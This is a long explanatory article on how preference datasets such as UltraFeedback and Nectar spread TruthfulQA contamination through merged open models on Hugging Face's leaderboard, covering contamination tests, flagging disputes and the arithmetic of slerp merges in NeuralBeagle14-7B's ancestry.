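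Lambert's post doesn't specify which version of the UltraFeedback preference data Tülu 2 used. The cleaned versions came too late, since Argilla already listed Tülu 2 as an UltraFeedback model when it introduced Notus. Lambert also confirms that Tülu 2 had trained on TruthfulQA prompts. Ai2 was following Zephyr's recipe, so it probably used Hugging Face's pairs as well.

The gains on AlpacaEval also call for some caution, because GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the test. A model could score higher by learning to produce the kinds of answers GPT-4 rates highly, without becoming more useful to people. Lambert called this a hard-to-measure form of contamination. The problem affects Zephyr and Notus as much as Tülu 2.

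Other records are less detailed. The card for a related model, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, names the binarized version in its opening sentence but has only "More information needed" under training data. The *Zephyr* entry in the European Open Source AI Index (OSAI) lists the data as UltraChat and `openbmb/UltraFeedback`, without mentioning the binarized version. That entry is for a 141-billion-parameter Zephyr model built on Mixtral-8x22B, but its source for the data is the card for Zephyr-7B-beta, so it is poor evidence that the larger model used UltraFeedback at all.

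The exact name of a dataset can matter to users. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, a discussion on the Hub page of StableLM Zephyr 3B, YodelJudo pointed out that the model had been trained on `HuggingFaceH4/ultrafeedback_binarized` and asked whether its makers had filtered out the test questions or planned a new release with one of the cleaned datasets. If the record had listed only UltraFeedback, YodelJudo would first have had to ask which version they used.

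Records that name the dataset version can still be wrong about who judged the responses. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) tests whether a small language model can label pairs well enough to replace people. It compares this approach with a baseline called "Human", defined as training on annotations that people provided. One of its three datasets is UltraFeedback Binarized, where the labels come from GPT-4's scores, so beating the "Human" baseline on that dataset means beating GPT-4's labels. The paper cites Cui and colleagues for the dataset, but they wrote the scoring instructions and did not make the binarized version.

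Two models described as "trained on UltraFeedback" can therefore have learned opposite preferences on the same prompt. Tracing the data requires at least the dataset's full Hub name, and preferably the revision. Argilla was working on repairing the original scores in late 2023, and if OpenBMB put the repaired scores under the old name, `openbmb/UltraFeedback` refers to different data before and after the change.

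### Whose idea of a good answer

*Helpful or Safe?* tests whether the binarized labels reflect a general idea of quality or one particular set of priorities. Three scorers each chose between the two answers in 500 random pairs. Two were general-purpose reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B and ArmoRM-8B, which picked UltraFeedback's chosen answer in 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs, respectively. The third was a component of ArmoRM that rates only safety and was trained on BeaverTails, a separate collection of safety judgments. It agreed with the label in 45.2% of the pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

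Skywork's result is the more informative of the two high figures because its developers had not trained it on UltraFeedback. It suggests that the labels reflect a standard of helpfulness that other reward models share. Both general-purpose models still preferred the rejected answer in about a quarter of the pairs. Some of those pairs may contain answers of similar quality, which is bound to happen when the rejected answer is picked at random.

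The gap between 45% and 73% makes the safety result look stronger than it is. The scorer and the labels agreed on 226 of 500 pairs, 24 fewer than expected by chance. The researchers put the probability of a deviation this large at 3.3% if agreement were random. With 500 pairs, the true rate of agreement could be from about 41% to just under 50%. The labels clearly don't track this scorer's safety ratings, but the evidence that they tend to contradict them is weak.

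Cui and colleagues did not set out to collect prompts about safety, so a random sample will include many pairs in which neither answer is dangerous. On those pairs, the safety scorer may be close to guessing, or it may respond to something else, such as length. A better test would use only pairs in which people agree that one answer is safer and the other more helpful. If the labels favoured the helpful answer in most of those pairs, that would be much stronger evidence of a hidden choice of values.

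The figures also come from only one binarized version. The mean of the four ratings gives truthfulness and honesty as much weight as helpfulness, and it picks a different winner for about half the prompts. Someone would have to repeat the test on Argilla's pairs to see whether they have the same tilt.

Zephyr shows how hard it is to trace a model's behaviour to a tilt in its preference labels. Its card warns that it is likely to produce problematic text when asked to, and labels that put helpfulness first could be one cause. Another could be the SFT data, from which Hugging Face removed dialogues in which the assistant said things like "I do not have emotions". The card reports that removing this kind of built-in caution made the model more helpful. Zephyr also stood out from the other models in the Tülu 2 paper on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, and Interconnects links this to the filtering.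 Tülu 2 was also trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, using almost the same settings but different SFT data, and it was not the outlier. The filtering is therefore a likelier cause than the preference labels, although the two models also started from different base models.

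## How leaderboard users traced test questions through merged models

In late 2023, many people compared open models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked them by their average score on six tests, including TruthfulQA. In the discussion *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, Nathan Lambert (natolambert) told the leaderboard's staff that UltraFeedback contained TruthfulQA prompts and had been used to train Zephyr-7B-beta and a model that Ai2 was still building. He thought this probably gave both models an unrealistic boost. A staff member asked him for a list of affected models, with sources, and later closed the discussion for inactivity.

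Leaderboard users began such a list in December, in the discussion *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. The opening post reported that a second preference dataset, Nectar, contained TruthfulQA prompts, which anyone could find because each row lists its source. It also reported that many of the top 7-billion-parameter models had used one of the two datasets or descended from models that had.

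Nectar was then only weeks old, built by researchers at UC Berkeley to train a chat model, Starling-7B. According to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, Nectar has 183,000 prompts with seven answers each. The seven answers to each prompt form 21 pairs, which gives 3.8 million comparisons in total. A TruthfulQA question in Nectar can therefore appear in 21 training pairs, while a binarized copy of UltraFeedback has one pair for it.

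### How the prompts raise the score

A question in the style of TruthfulQA might be "Can you stand an egg on its end only at the equinox?" The leaderboard used a multiple-choice version that lists several answers, some true and some false. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each listed answer, rather than having the model write its own. The model's score on the question is the true answers' share of the total probability. If the true answers have a combined probability of 0.02 and so do the false ones, the score is 50%.

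A preference dataset can raise this score without containing any of TruthfulQA's answers. Suppose one pair's chosen answer says that an egg will balance on any day if you are patient, and its rejected answer repeats the myth. DPO on that pair will tend to make similar true statements more probable relative to the false ones. If the probability of the true answers rises to 0.04 and that of the false ones falls to 0.01, the score becomes 80%. Although the model has learned something correct about eggs, its score on this question no longer helps estimate how it handles misconceptions in general, which is the purpose of the test.

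TruthfulQA counted for a sixth of the leaderboard average, so five extra points on the test raised the average by about 0.8, enough to change the order near the top. But training on the prompts didn't guarantee a high score. Zephyr scored 57.45, while the models users were now tracing scored close to 70.

### From Nectar to GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B

A user called HDiffusion went through the top 20 and listed ten models that seemed to trace back to one of the two datasets. One chain on the list has four steps after Nectar.

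The first model is LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO. Its model card, by viethq188, has one sentence on training, which describes DPO on LeoScorpius-7B with Nectar and links to the dataset. The card's metadata contains a licence and test results but no `datasets` or `base_model` field, so searching the Hub's metadata for models trained on Nectar would miss this one.

A commenter in another discussion, *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3*, noted that this round of DPO had raised the TruthfulQA score from 63.95 to 68.83. The starting model, LeoScorpius-7B, had probably already been exposed to the same questions, so the 63.95 may also have been too high. LeoScorpius-7B was itself a merge, and *LeoScorpius-7B* (2023), a page from the model-hosting company Featherless, lists Marcoroni-7B-v3 among its ancestors. Marcoroni's developers wrote in the same discussion that they had used parts of three preference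 datasets, including Nectar and Argilla's pairs from UltraFeedback.

Jan, which makes a desktop program for running models offline, created the second model, trinity-v1, without new training by merging LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO with GreenNodeLM-7B-v1olet. According to the model card, Jan's *trinity-v1*, these were the best models on the leaderboard on 14 December, so Jan chose them by a ranking that the test questions had helped to decide. The merge used slerp (spherical linear interpolation), which blends the matching weights of two models along an arc, and took roughly half from each. Trinity-v1 scored 69.31 on TruthfulQA. Jan had no dataset to declare, and the Hub's model tree later showed five merges made from trinity-v1 but no parent, so the link to LeoScorpius appears only in the text of the card.

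The next model, go-bruins-v2.1.1, is trinity-v1 with further DPO on `Intel/orca_dpo_pairs`, a different preference dataset, according to Featherless' *go-bruins-v2.1.1* (2023). Someone who looked only for the data used in the latest round would find only Intel's pairs. rwitz2's Hub page for the model, *go-bruins-v2.1.1*, has no dataset among its tags. A user put the model's TruthfulQA score at 70. Witzman's *Go Bruins V2* reported a score of 59.7 for the earlier go-bruins-v2, but its developer had trained that model on other data, so the whole difference can't be attributed to Nectar.

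The last model is GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B, which, according to HDiffusion, contained go-bruins-v2.1.1. That link is now hard to check because the model was not among the ten listed on the Hub page of its maker, GreenNode, in mid-2026. The pages for two other GreenNode models on the list had already disappeared when HDiffusion looked into them, so HDiffusion relied on memory for what they contained.

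Featherless dates LeoScorpius-7B to 12 December and go-bruins-v2.1.1 to 14 December, so a round of DPO, a merge and another round of DPO took about two days.

### What the contamination test measured

Hugging Face staff tested the models and reported that they were contaminated with at least TruthfulQA. Their testing program was unfinished and unreleased. Meanwhile, a user had put a similar test online, and Yeyito's *Tool* explained how to use it.

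The test looks for text that a model predicts suspiciously well. Training on a text makes its exact wording more probable, but a high probability is weak evidence on its own, because any model can easily predict plain, common wording. A model would assign a high probability to "How long do boiled eggs keep in the fridge?" even if it had never seen the question. The program therefore also runs a reference model, ideally one that never trained on the benchmark, to get a baseline for how predictable each question should be. It reports a figure between 0 and 1 for the whole benchmark. The original script's developers considered it highly likely that a model had trained on the benchmark if the figure was above 0.85.

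The results depend heavily on the choice of reference model. Yeyito began with the script's default, the first Llama 7B. With Llama as the reference, Mistral-7B scored 0.91 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Most of the suspected 7B models were built on Mistral, so they could score high because of something in Mistral's pretraining, regardless of what their developers had added. Another user suggested comparing Mistral's fine-tunes with Mistral itself, and Yeyito made that the default. Soon afterwards, Orca 2 scored very high on every test, and the same user pointed out that Yeyito had compared it with Mistral although it was built on Llama 2.

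This made ancestry records useful to the people running the tests. A user called killawhale2 pointed out in the Nectar discussion that nobody can choose a suitable reference model without knowing a model's parents. With good records, staff could also run fewer tests, by testing one popular ancestor instead of every model descended from it. Computing power was limited, and staff had not saved the detailed probabilities from their earlier evaluations, so testing the whole leaderboard would have meant running every model again.

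If trinity-v1 tests positive, the models made from it may be contaminated too, but a negative result wouldn't rule that out, since their developers may have added contaminated data later. The nearest parent can also be a poor reference for the test. LeoScorpius-7B, the obvious reference for LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, probably descended from a model trained on Nectar. Yeyito came to think that a contaminated model should test positive even against a contaminated reference, but didn't show how reliably this works.

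Several of Yeyito's results also show that the test was rough. Zephyr scored 0.7 to 0.8 on GSM8K, lower than its parent model, Mistral, although fine-tuning can't remove anything from a model's past training data. Nearly every model scored 0.01 or 0.02 on another benchmark, Winogrande, and Yeyito withdrew those results because the code was probably broken. A merge that included MetaMath, a model tuned on mathematics problems, scored 0.99 on GSM8K. A MetaMath developer replied that their data came from GSM8K's training questions, not its test questions. If so, training on questions that merely resemble the benchmark's may also raise a model's score.

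Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, later found that none of the techniques he tested could reliably separate contaminated mathematics questions from clean ones. He suspected this was because the questions had entered pretraining by accident, which leaves fainter traces than fine-tuning does. The TruthfulQA prompts had entered during fine-tuning, so they were probably easier to detect. For LeoScorpius, the test result also agreed with a card that named the dataset, and the two together are much stronger evidence than either alone.

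Yeyito asked people not to use the scores to accuse anyone of cheating, and eventually stopped testing because it cost too much.

### Where the tracing went wrong

HDiffusion's list included Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, as a model trained on binarized UltraFeedback, and its fine-tune meow. Someone then pointed out that Upstage had used `allenai/ultrafeedback_binarized_cleaned`, Ai2's version without the TruthfulQA prompts. HDiffusion added notes to both entries, which left eight suspects. The correction covered only TruthfulQA, but meow scored 0.95 on GSM8K in Yeyito's test, which neither the UltraFeedback prompts nor the removal of the TruthfulQA prompts would explain.

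The user rishiraj, who had made meow, went on to trace other models. In rishiraj's *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, one commenter included Zephyr-7B-beta among the models tuned on Nectar. This is almost certainly wrong. Zephyr's card on Hugging Face lists two other datasets, one from UltraChat and the binarized UltraFeedback. The dates don't fit either, since the Zephyr paper came out in October 2023 and Nectar was built for Starling-7B, which was still news on 4 December, when Price (2023) passed on a report of its release in *UC Berkeley Researchers Present Starling-7B, An Open LLM*. The commenter was still right to call Zephyr contaminated, because it had trained on TruthfulQA prompts through UltraFeedback.

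In a similar case, rishiraj described Marcoroni-7B-v3's DPO training as "mysterious" in the Nectar discussion and traced the suspected contamination to a parent related to Cybertron, a model family with a flagged member. HDiffusion later pointed out that staff had flagged version 3 of Cybertron, while Marcoroni descended from version 2. A simpler explanation was that Marcoroni's developers had named Nectar and Argilla's pairs as training data in a different discussion, and both contain TruthfulQA prompts. The developers said they had removed "possible duplicate parts" and used only some of the data, which may have excluded a few of the prompts, but nothing suggests that they looked for test questions.

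The longest dispute was about MistralTrix-v1, by a hobbyist called CultriX. Another user, kno10, first claimed that it was trained on a suspect Intel dataset. That accusation failed because CultriX had published the training code, which loaded a different dataset, `Intel/orca_dpo_pairs`. kno10 then looked at the models it was built from and opened a new discussion, *[FLAG] CultriX/MistralTrix-v1*. MistralTrix came from a merge of two models, quantum-v0.01 and mistral-7b-dpo-v5, and staff had flagged both.

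CultriX asked how anyone knew those two models were contaminated. Their flags linked to the Nectar discussion, but a search there for their names found only kno10's own recent post. The leaderboard's maintainer, Clémentine Fourrier, agreed there was no easy way to recover the reason for the flags. Staff might have linked the wrong discussion, or somebody might have edited the explanation out of a comment.

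A commenter then offered what they called a documented chain, from MistralTrix through quantum-dpo-v0.1, go-bruins-v2.1.1, trinity-v1 and LeoScorpius to Nectar. The later links match the cards, but the first one doesn't. According to kno10's own reading of the card, the merge behind MistralTrix used quantum-v0.01, while the evidence in the Nectar discussion concerned quantum-dpo-v0.1. The two models have similar names and the same developer, but nobody showed that one came from the other, so the discussion doesn't establish that MistralTrix was contaminated, though it may well have been. CultriX accepted the chain "if that is the case". kno10 assumed that mistral-7b-dpo-v5 was contaminated because its scores were very close to those of a merge with flagged parents.

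CultriX also complained of being treated as "guilty until proven innocent". Fourrier answered that staff hadn't flagged MistralTrix and that it was missing from the main view only because the leaderboard hid all merges by default. The complaint is still partly valid for models that staff did flag because of their parents. A contaminated ancestor shows that some of a model's weights were trained on test questions, but not how much this raised the model's score, particularly after several merges.

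Other developers objected to the flagging. One, fblgit, compared it to the Salem witch trials and argued that applying a GSM8K rule consistently would remove the top 50 models of this size, even though many had improved. He wanted Hugging Face to replace the test. Users who relied on go-bruins-v2.1.1 for stories and dialogue said it was the best small model they had tried, and staff didn't dispute this. According to one reply, a flagged model could stay on the leaderboard, and the flag only meant that its scores were probably higher than they should be.

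### What Hugging Face changed

Staff flagged the models from the Nectar discussion, began hiding flagged models by default, and kept the list by hand. When CoreyMorris's *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data* proposed a public dataset of contaminated models, staff refused to automate flagging because people might use automated flags against competitors. In Habib's *flag model*, an update to the leaderboard's code, each entry has the model's name and a link to a discussion, but not the reason for the flag or the name of the person who reported it. After the MistralTrix dispute, Fourrier said she should start recording both.

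Users also kept reporting models faster than staff could check them. MichaelKarpe's *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models* used model cards to trace later merges back to two models contaminated with Winogrande. To him, every 7B model ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. Staff flagged the models he named. Another user had tried to report some of them earlier, but the Hub limited new accounts to one post a day.

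The staff's main response to rishiraj was that this was a metadata problem. The leaderboard had begun to reject models without a card or a licence tag, but Fourrier wrote that there were "no good ways at the moment" to make developers declare their fine-tuning datasets or parent models. A program can check that a field is filled in, but not whether the entry is true or complete. Marcoroni-7B-v3's developers, for example, had needed a card to submit their model, so they copied the one for version 2 and changed the version number. They said they replaced it within a few hours, but another user had seen the copied card and accused them of lying.

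Stricter flagging also gave developers a reason to write less about how they built their models. Users could trace LeoScorpius because viethq188 had named Nectar, and MichaelKarpe thanked the makers of the models he reported for being open about their parent models. One commenter thought it unfair that these developers' models were flagged while others escaped because nobody knew what they were built on. Developers could also usually avoid a flag by deleting a model. After Marcoroni-7B-v3 disappeared from the Hub, staff marked its results as deleted, and rishiraj complained that many models made from it were still on the leaderboard.

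During the Nectar discussion, a staff member said that `base_model` already worked for models with one parent and that a better way to record merges would be ready soon. The field now accepts several parents, though authors can still leave it blank. In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six of the leaderboard's tests with harder ones, so training on TruthfulQA prompts no longer helped a model climb the ranking.

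## The ancestry of NeuralBeagle14-7B: what merging and further tuning pass on

NeuralBeagle14-7B is a 7-billion-parameter chat model by Maxime Labonne, who publishes on the Hub as mlabonne. The model's card, mlabonne's *NeuralBeagle14-7B* (2024), reports that it ranked first among models of about its size on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and warns that some other models were "contaminated on purpose". But some of NeuralBeagle's own ancestors had been flagged. Labonne built it by alternating merges with DPO, partly on top of other people's merges. The cards show that one preference dataset reached it by several routes, and the merge settings allow an estimate of how much of each ancestor is left.

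### From NeuralBeagle back to Marcoroni

The tree below has the newest model at the top and each model's parents indented under it.

```
NeuralBeagle14-7B                      DPO
└─ Beagle14-7B                         merge
   ├─ UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1              DPO
   └─ distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp  DPO
      └─ Marcoro14-7B-slerp            merge
         ├─ Marcoroni-7B-v3            DPO (deleted)
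         └─ Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1   merge
            ├─ Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0  merge of 14 models
            └─ trinity-v1              merge
```

According to his model card, Labonne made NeuralBeagle14-7B by fine-tuning Beagle14-7B with DPO on `argilla/distilabel-intel-orca-dpo-pairs`. This is Argilla's scored version of `Intel/orca_dpo_pairs`, which also came up in the MistralTrix dispute. The Argilla dataset is named only in the card's text, and the metadata has a `base_model` entry but no `datasets` field.

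Beagle14-7B is a merge of two models, and mlabonne's *Beagle14-7B* (2024) lists both, along with the full merge settings. One of them, UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1, was developed by fblgit, who had compared the flagging to a witch trial. fblgit's *UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1* says the model was made by tuning Intel's then-latest neural-chat model with DPO on "curated" pairs from Bagel, a large mixture of public datasets. fblgit prepared the data with Bagel's code, including its step for removing benchmark questions.

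Labonne's card links to version 0.3 of Bagel. The card for *bagel dpo 7b v0.1*, a model trained on an earlier version, lists preference data that includes Intel's pairs, "truthy" (pairs about common misconceptions) and "toxic-dpo" (meant to undo a model's refusals). Another Bagel card, *A bagel, with everything (except DPO)*, also lists UltraFeedback, limited to items whose chosen answer scored 8 or higher. Version 0.3 probably had a similar mixture, but the word "curated" suggests that fblgit used only part of it.

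The other parent of Beagle14-7B is the best-documented model in the tree. The card for Argilla's *distilabeled Marcoro14 7B Slerp* lists the dataset and the parent model in its metadata and includes the code that loads the pairs. The code drops ties, pairs whose chosen answer scored below 8, and pairs that use GSM8K's training questions. Argilla's first run took less than an hour on one graphics processor, and Argilla stopped it after 200 steps, before it had gone through all the pairs. Argilla also released a version trained on a full pass. Labonne thanked Argilla for the dataset and the recipe, but his own card doesn't include the filter, so NeuralBeagle may have been trained on pairs that Argilla left out.

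Argilla had started from `mlabonne/Marcoro14-7B-slerp`, another of Labonne's merges. Its card lists no dataset, which is normal for a merge, and gives the two parents as tags instead of in the `base_model` field.

EmbeddedLLM made one of these parents by merging 14 models and then merging the result with trinity-v1. Leaderboard staff had flagged trinity-v1 because half of it came from a model tuned on Nectar. In a notice dated 19 December 2023 at the top of *Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1* (2023), EmbeddedLLM refers to the contamination reports and singles out trinity-v1 and two of the 14 models, Starling-LM-7B-alpha and MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling. It also announces a new merge without them, but NeuralBeagle descends from the old one. Four weeks after the notice, Labonne called NeuralBeagle probably the best 7B model available.

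The other parent of Marcoro14 was Marcoroni-7B-v3. Its developers named their three sources of DPO data in a leaderboard discussion, but they used only parts of them, and there is no list of the pairs they kept. They started from MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, which was partly made from Starling-LM-7B-alpha, according to Featherless' *MetaMath Cybertron Starling* (2023). Nectar therefore reached Marcoroni both through Starling and through Marcoroni's own DPO.

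The trace stops there because somebody deleted Marcoroni's repository, along with its card and revision history. The revision history matters because the developers explained in *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3* that their first upload had faulty weights, which they replaced under the same name. A compressed copy survives in TheBloke's *Marcoroni-7B-v3-GGUF* (2023), uploaded on 11 December, but it could be of either version.

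### One dataset by six routes

In his card for NeuralBeagle, Labonne wrote that he might be "overexploiting" Argilla's dataset, since it or Intel's original was already present in several of the models he was merging. Other cards support this. One of EmbeddedLLM's 14 models is Labonne's NeuralHermes, and mlabonne's *NeuralHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B* describes DPO on a reformatted copy of Intel's pairs. The neural-chat model that UNA-TheBeagle is built on was probably trained on the same pairs, since Intel's card for an earlier release, *neural-chat-7b-v3-1*, lists them.

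| Where Intel's pairs entered | Version of the dataset | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralBeagle14-7B | Argilla's | Text of its card |
| distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Argilla's, filtered | Metadata and code on its card |
| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | Part of Intel's original | Developers' comment |
| NeuralHermes, one of the 14 models | Labonne's reformatted copy | Text of its card |
| UNA-TheBeagle, through Bagel | Probably part of Intel's original | Card for another Bagel version |
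| UNA-TheBeagle, through neural-chat | Probably Intel's original | Card for an earlier neural-chat version |

The dataset appears under three different Hub names in this table, and two of the routes are only probable. Someone who read only NeuralBeagle's card would count one round of training on these pairs, but the model and its ancestors had at least four in total.

Repeating DPO on the same pairs can push an old preference further, because each round measures progress from the model it starts with. Suppose an ancestor has already learned to prefer the long answer about boiled eggs, and a developer runs DPO on its descendant with the same pair. The reference model is a copy of the descendant, so at the start neither answer's probability has shifted and the loss is back at 0.69. The pair then affects the weights as strongly as it would in a model that had never seen it.

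### The family-tree tool and Labonne's reply

Labonne also wrote *Model Family Tree*, a program that draws this kind of tree. NeuralBeagle14-7B is the default example in its code. The program colours each model green, red or grey for a permissive, non-commercial or unknown licence. When he announced it, Labonne said it should help people choose the right licence for a merge, and he hoped to find out whether models from distant branches merge better than close relatives.

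The program starts from one model and reads the `base_model` field of its card. If the field is empty, it looks for tags that contain a slash, as in "owner/model", which lets it find the parents of Marcoro14. As a last resort, it downloads the merge's settings file, but this step is useless because a programming error makes the code check the file one byte at a time, so it never checks a whole name. The program then repeats the process for every parent. A branch ends at any card without a licence entry, because the program looks up the licence before it looks for parents and stops if there isn't one.

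Marcoroni-7B-v3 appears in such a tree as a grey box with nothing above it. Trinity-v1 probably has nothing above it either, since its card describes its parents only in the text, so the tree would also miss the link to Nectar, which runs through those parents. The program never reads the `datasets` field, so even a complete tree would show which cards to open but no preference datasets. The tree also depends on when someone draws it. A page from the history of EmbeddedLLM's merge shows that Labonne proposed an edit to its metadata to "link all the parent models". Such an edit, if accepted, adds branches to the trees of all the merge's descendants.

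In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a commenter traced NeuralBeagle's ancestry to Marcoroni and EmbeddedLLM's merge and called NeuralBeagle "definitely contaminated". Labonne agreed that all these models, including his own, should carry a flag. He wrote that he was embarrassed to have unknowingly spread contaminated models and was rebuilding his "merge pyramid" on healthier foundations, beginning with Darewin-7B. He wanted the old models hidden from the leaderboard's default view but kept on the Hub. He also thought GSM8K and TruthfulQA were bad benchmarks and that the current merges seemed to perform better than uncontaminated models.

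The model cards support the commenter's chain, but they don't show how much of the contaminated training was still in NeuralBeagle after several merges. Working that out takes some arithmetic.

### What a merge does to earlier tuning

Nearly all the weights of a tuned model are close to those of the model it started from. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the common starting point, here Mistral-7B, then a tuned model A has weights $\theta_0 + \Delta_A$, where $\Delta_A$ is everything that later training added. A linear merge of A and B takes a weighted average:

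$$\theta = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B = \theta_0 + (1-t)\,\Delta_A + t\,\Delta_B$$

The setting $t$ is B's share. At $t = 0.5$, the merged model keeps all of Mistral and half of each change.

All of Labonne's merges in this tree use slerp, which follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. As kosti explains in *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, it takes account of the angle between the two sets of weights and works on only two models at a time. One of them is the "base model", which slerp returns unchanged at $t = 0$. With $\Omega$ as the angle, the formula is:

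$$\theta = \frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_A + \frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_B, \qquad \cos\Omega = \frac{\theta_A \cdot \theta_B}{|\theta_A|\,|\theta_B|}$$

Two models tuned from the same parent have weights that point in almost the same direction, so merging them with slerp at $t = 0.5$ is very nearly plain averaging. At an angle of 10 degrees, slerp multiplies each model's weights by 0.502, compared with 0.707 at right angles. The halving rule therefore holds for these merges too.

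If preference tuning raises a weight from 1.00 to 1.08 in an ancestor P, merging P equally with a model where that weight is still 1.00 gives 1.04. A second such merge gives 1.02, which retains a quarter of the original change. But if two developers each merge P with a model where the weight is 1.00, and a third developer merges their two results equally, the child still has 1.04, because each parent contributes a quarter of the original change. Developers who merge the current top models without noticing that they share an ancestor can therefore keep passing on that ancestor's tuning indefinitely.

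Marcoroni reached NeuralBeagle by more than one branch. In the short one, it passed through two merges, Marcoro14 and Beagle14, which leaves a quarter of its change if each merge halves it. In a longer one, developers merged it into a model described in Featherless' *v1olet marcoroni go bruins merge 7B* (2023). That model went into LeoScorpius-7B, according to Featherless, and from there into trinity-v1. This longer branch has six merges in all and adds one sixty-fourth, bringing the total for the two branches to about 27%. The v1olet merge is also one of EmbeddedLLM's 14 models, which creates a further branch.

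It is hard to estimate how much came through those 14 models, because EmbeddedLLM combined them with a different method, DARE-TIES. DARE deletes a random part of each model's changes and scales up the rest to compensate. For each weight, TIES then adds up the positive and negative changes separately, keeps those with the larger total and averages them. If three models change a weight by +0.04, +0.02 and −0.03, TIES drops the negative change and averages the other two to get +0.03, whereas a plain average is +0.01. As a result, a preference that most of the parents don't share can disappear completely, and a common one comes through stronger than in a plain average.

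### How much of each ancestor is left

Equal halves are only an approximation, because the cards give separate values of $t$ for different parts of the model. A model like Mistral-7B has 32 layers, each with attention weights, which pass information between words, and feed-forward weights, which then process the information for each word. All three slerp merges between trinity-v1 and Beagle14 use the values 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 for attention, spaced evenly from the first layer to the last and changing gradually in between. They use 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for the feed-forward weights. Both sets average 0.5, so each merge taken alone is an even mix overall.

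Because two developers used the same settings three times in a row, the merges together are far from even. Multiplying the shares and treating slerp as a plain average gives these figures for the attention weights of Beagle14, in percent:

| Ancestor | First layer | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Last layer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNA-TheBeagle | 100 | 50 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
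| Marcoroni, short branch only | 0 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 18 |
| EmbeddedLLM's 14 models | 0 | 13 | 6 | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| trinity-v1 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 34 | 100 | 23 |

If each merge had combined its two parents equally, trinity-v1 would have contributed 12.5% of the weights and Marcoroni's short branch 25%. Trinity-v1, the flagged merge at the bottom of the tree, actually has almost twice that expected share. It supplies all the attention weights in the last layer, apart from whatever Argilla's DPO changed. The feed-forward weights have nearly the same average shares but the opposite pattern across layers, with trinity-v1 supplying the whole first layer.

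Trinity-v1 was itself a merge, and the settings on Jan's model card can be used to trace the contribution of the model that viethq188 tuned directly on Nectar. That model makes up about 9% of Beagle14 on average and 35% of the last layer's attention weights. NeuralBeagle has the same shares, plus the full weight change from Labonne's final round of DPO.

### Why a share of the weights isn't a share of the behaviour

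Suppose a model must choose between the short and the long answer about boiled eggs. Before preference tuning, the long answer's log-probability is 5 lower than the short one's, so the model picks the long answer 0.7% of the time. Tuning raises the long answer's log-probability by 10 relative to the short one's, so the model now picks it 99.3% of the time. If a merge keeps half of that change, the two log-probabilities are equal and the model picks each answer half the time. If a merge keeps a quarter, the long answer's log-probability is still 2.5 lower and the model picks it 7.6% of the time.

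A quarter of the change in the weights produces only 7% of the change in behaviour. If a second branch contributes another quarter, the rate of long answers rises back to 50%. If the original tuning had pushed the model far past the tipping point, a quarter of the weight change might have kept almost all of the preference. The original tuning would look equally successful in both cases, because a model that picks the long answer 99.3% of the time is hard to tell from one that picks it 99.99% of the time.

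The example also assumes that log-probabilities change in proportion to changes in the weights, which is roughly true only when the changes are small. Each layer processes the output of the layers before it, and a merge can combine an early layer mostly from one parent with a late layer entirely from another. That late layer was tuned to work with its own parent's early layers, which the merged model doesn't keep intact. The table above can therefore rule out an ancestor's influence on a particular set of weights, but it can't predict how NeuralBeagle answers.

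### What the scores show about survival

The cards report leaderboard results for four successive models, two of them merges and two made by DPO on Argilla's pairs.

| Model | Last step | TruthfulQA | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Merge | 63.54 | 73.01 |
| distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | DPO | 65.10 | 73.63 |
| Beagle14-7B | Merge | 68.88 | 74.76 |
| NeuralBeagle14-7B | DPO | 69.93 | 74.74 |

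Argilla's DPO raised the average benchmark score by 0.62 points. Labonne's DPO with the same dataset, one merge later, left the average unchanged. TruthfulQA rose by about one point and GSM8K fell by about the same amount. Labonne suggested that an unlucky run or too much reuse of the dataset might explain this. On a different set of tests, NeuralBeagle scored 60.25 and Beagle14 scored 59.40, so it's unclear whether the second round of DPO helped.

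The largest jump in TruthfulQA, 3.78 points, came from merging in UNA-TheBeagle, without any new training. Bagel's pairs about common misconceptions could explain some of it, and they would be legitimate training data unless they overlap with the test questions. One commenter in the Marcoroni discussion explained such jumps differently. Based on private tests that nobody else could check, the commenter thought that fine-tuning a slerp merge makes it more "stubborn", meaning that it relies more on its tuning and less on what it learned in pretraining, including the falsehoods. If so, TruthfulQA scores could rise without contamination.

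Labonne's impression that merges were better also deserves some doubt, because the merges people see on a leaderboard are the ones that turned out well. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, removed much of that selection. They used six methods to merge fine-tuned versions of four open base models, with twelve versions per base whose training goals could overlap or conflict, as they do on the Hub. They then compared each merge with its base model and with the best of the fine-tuned versions on sixteen benchmarks.

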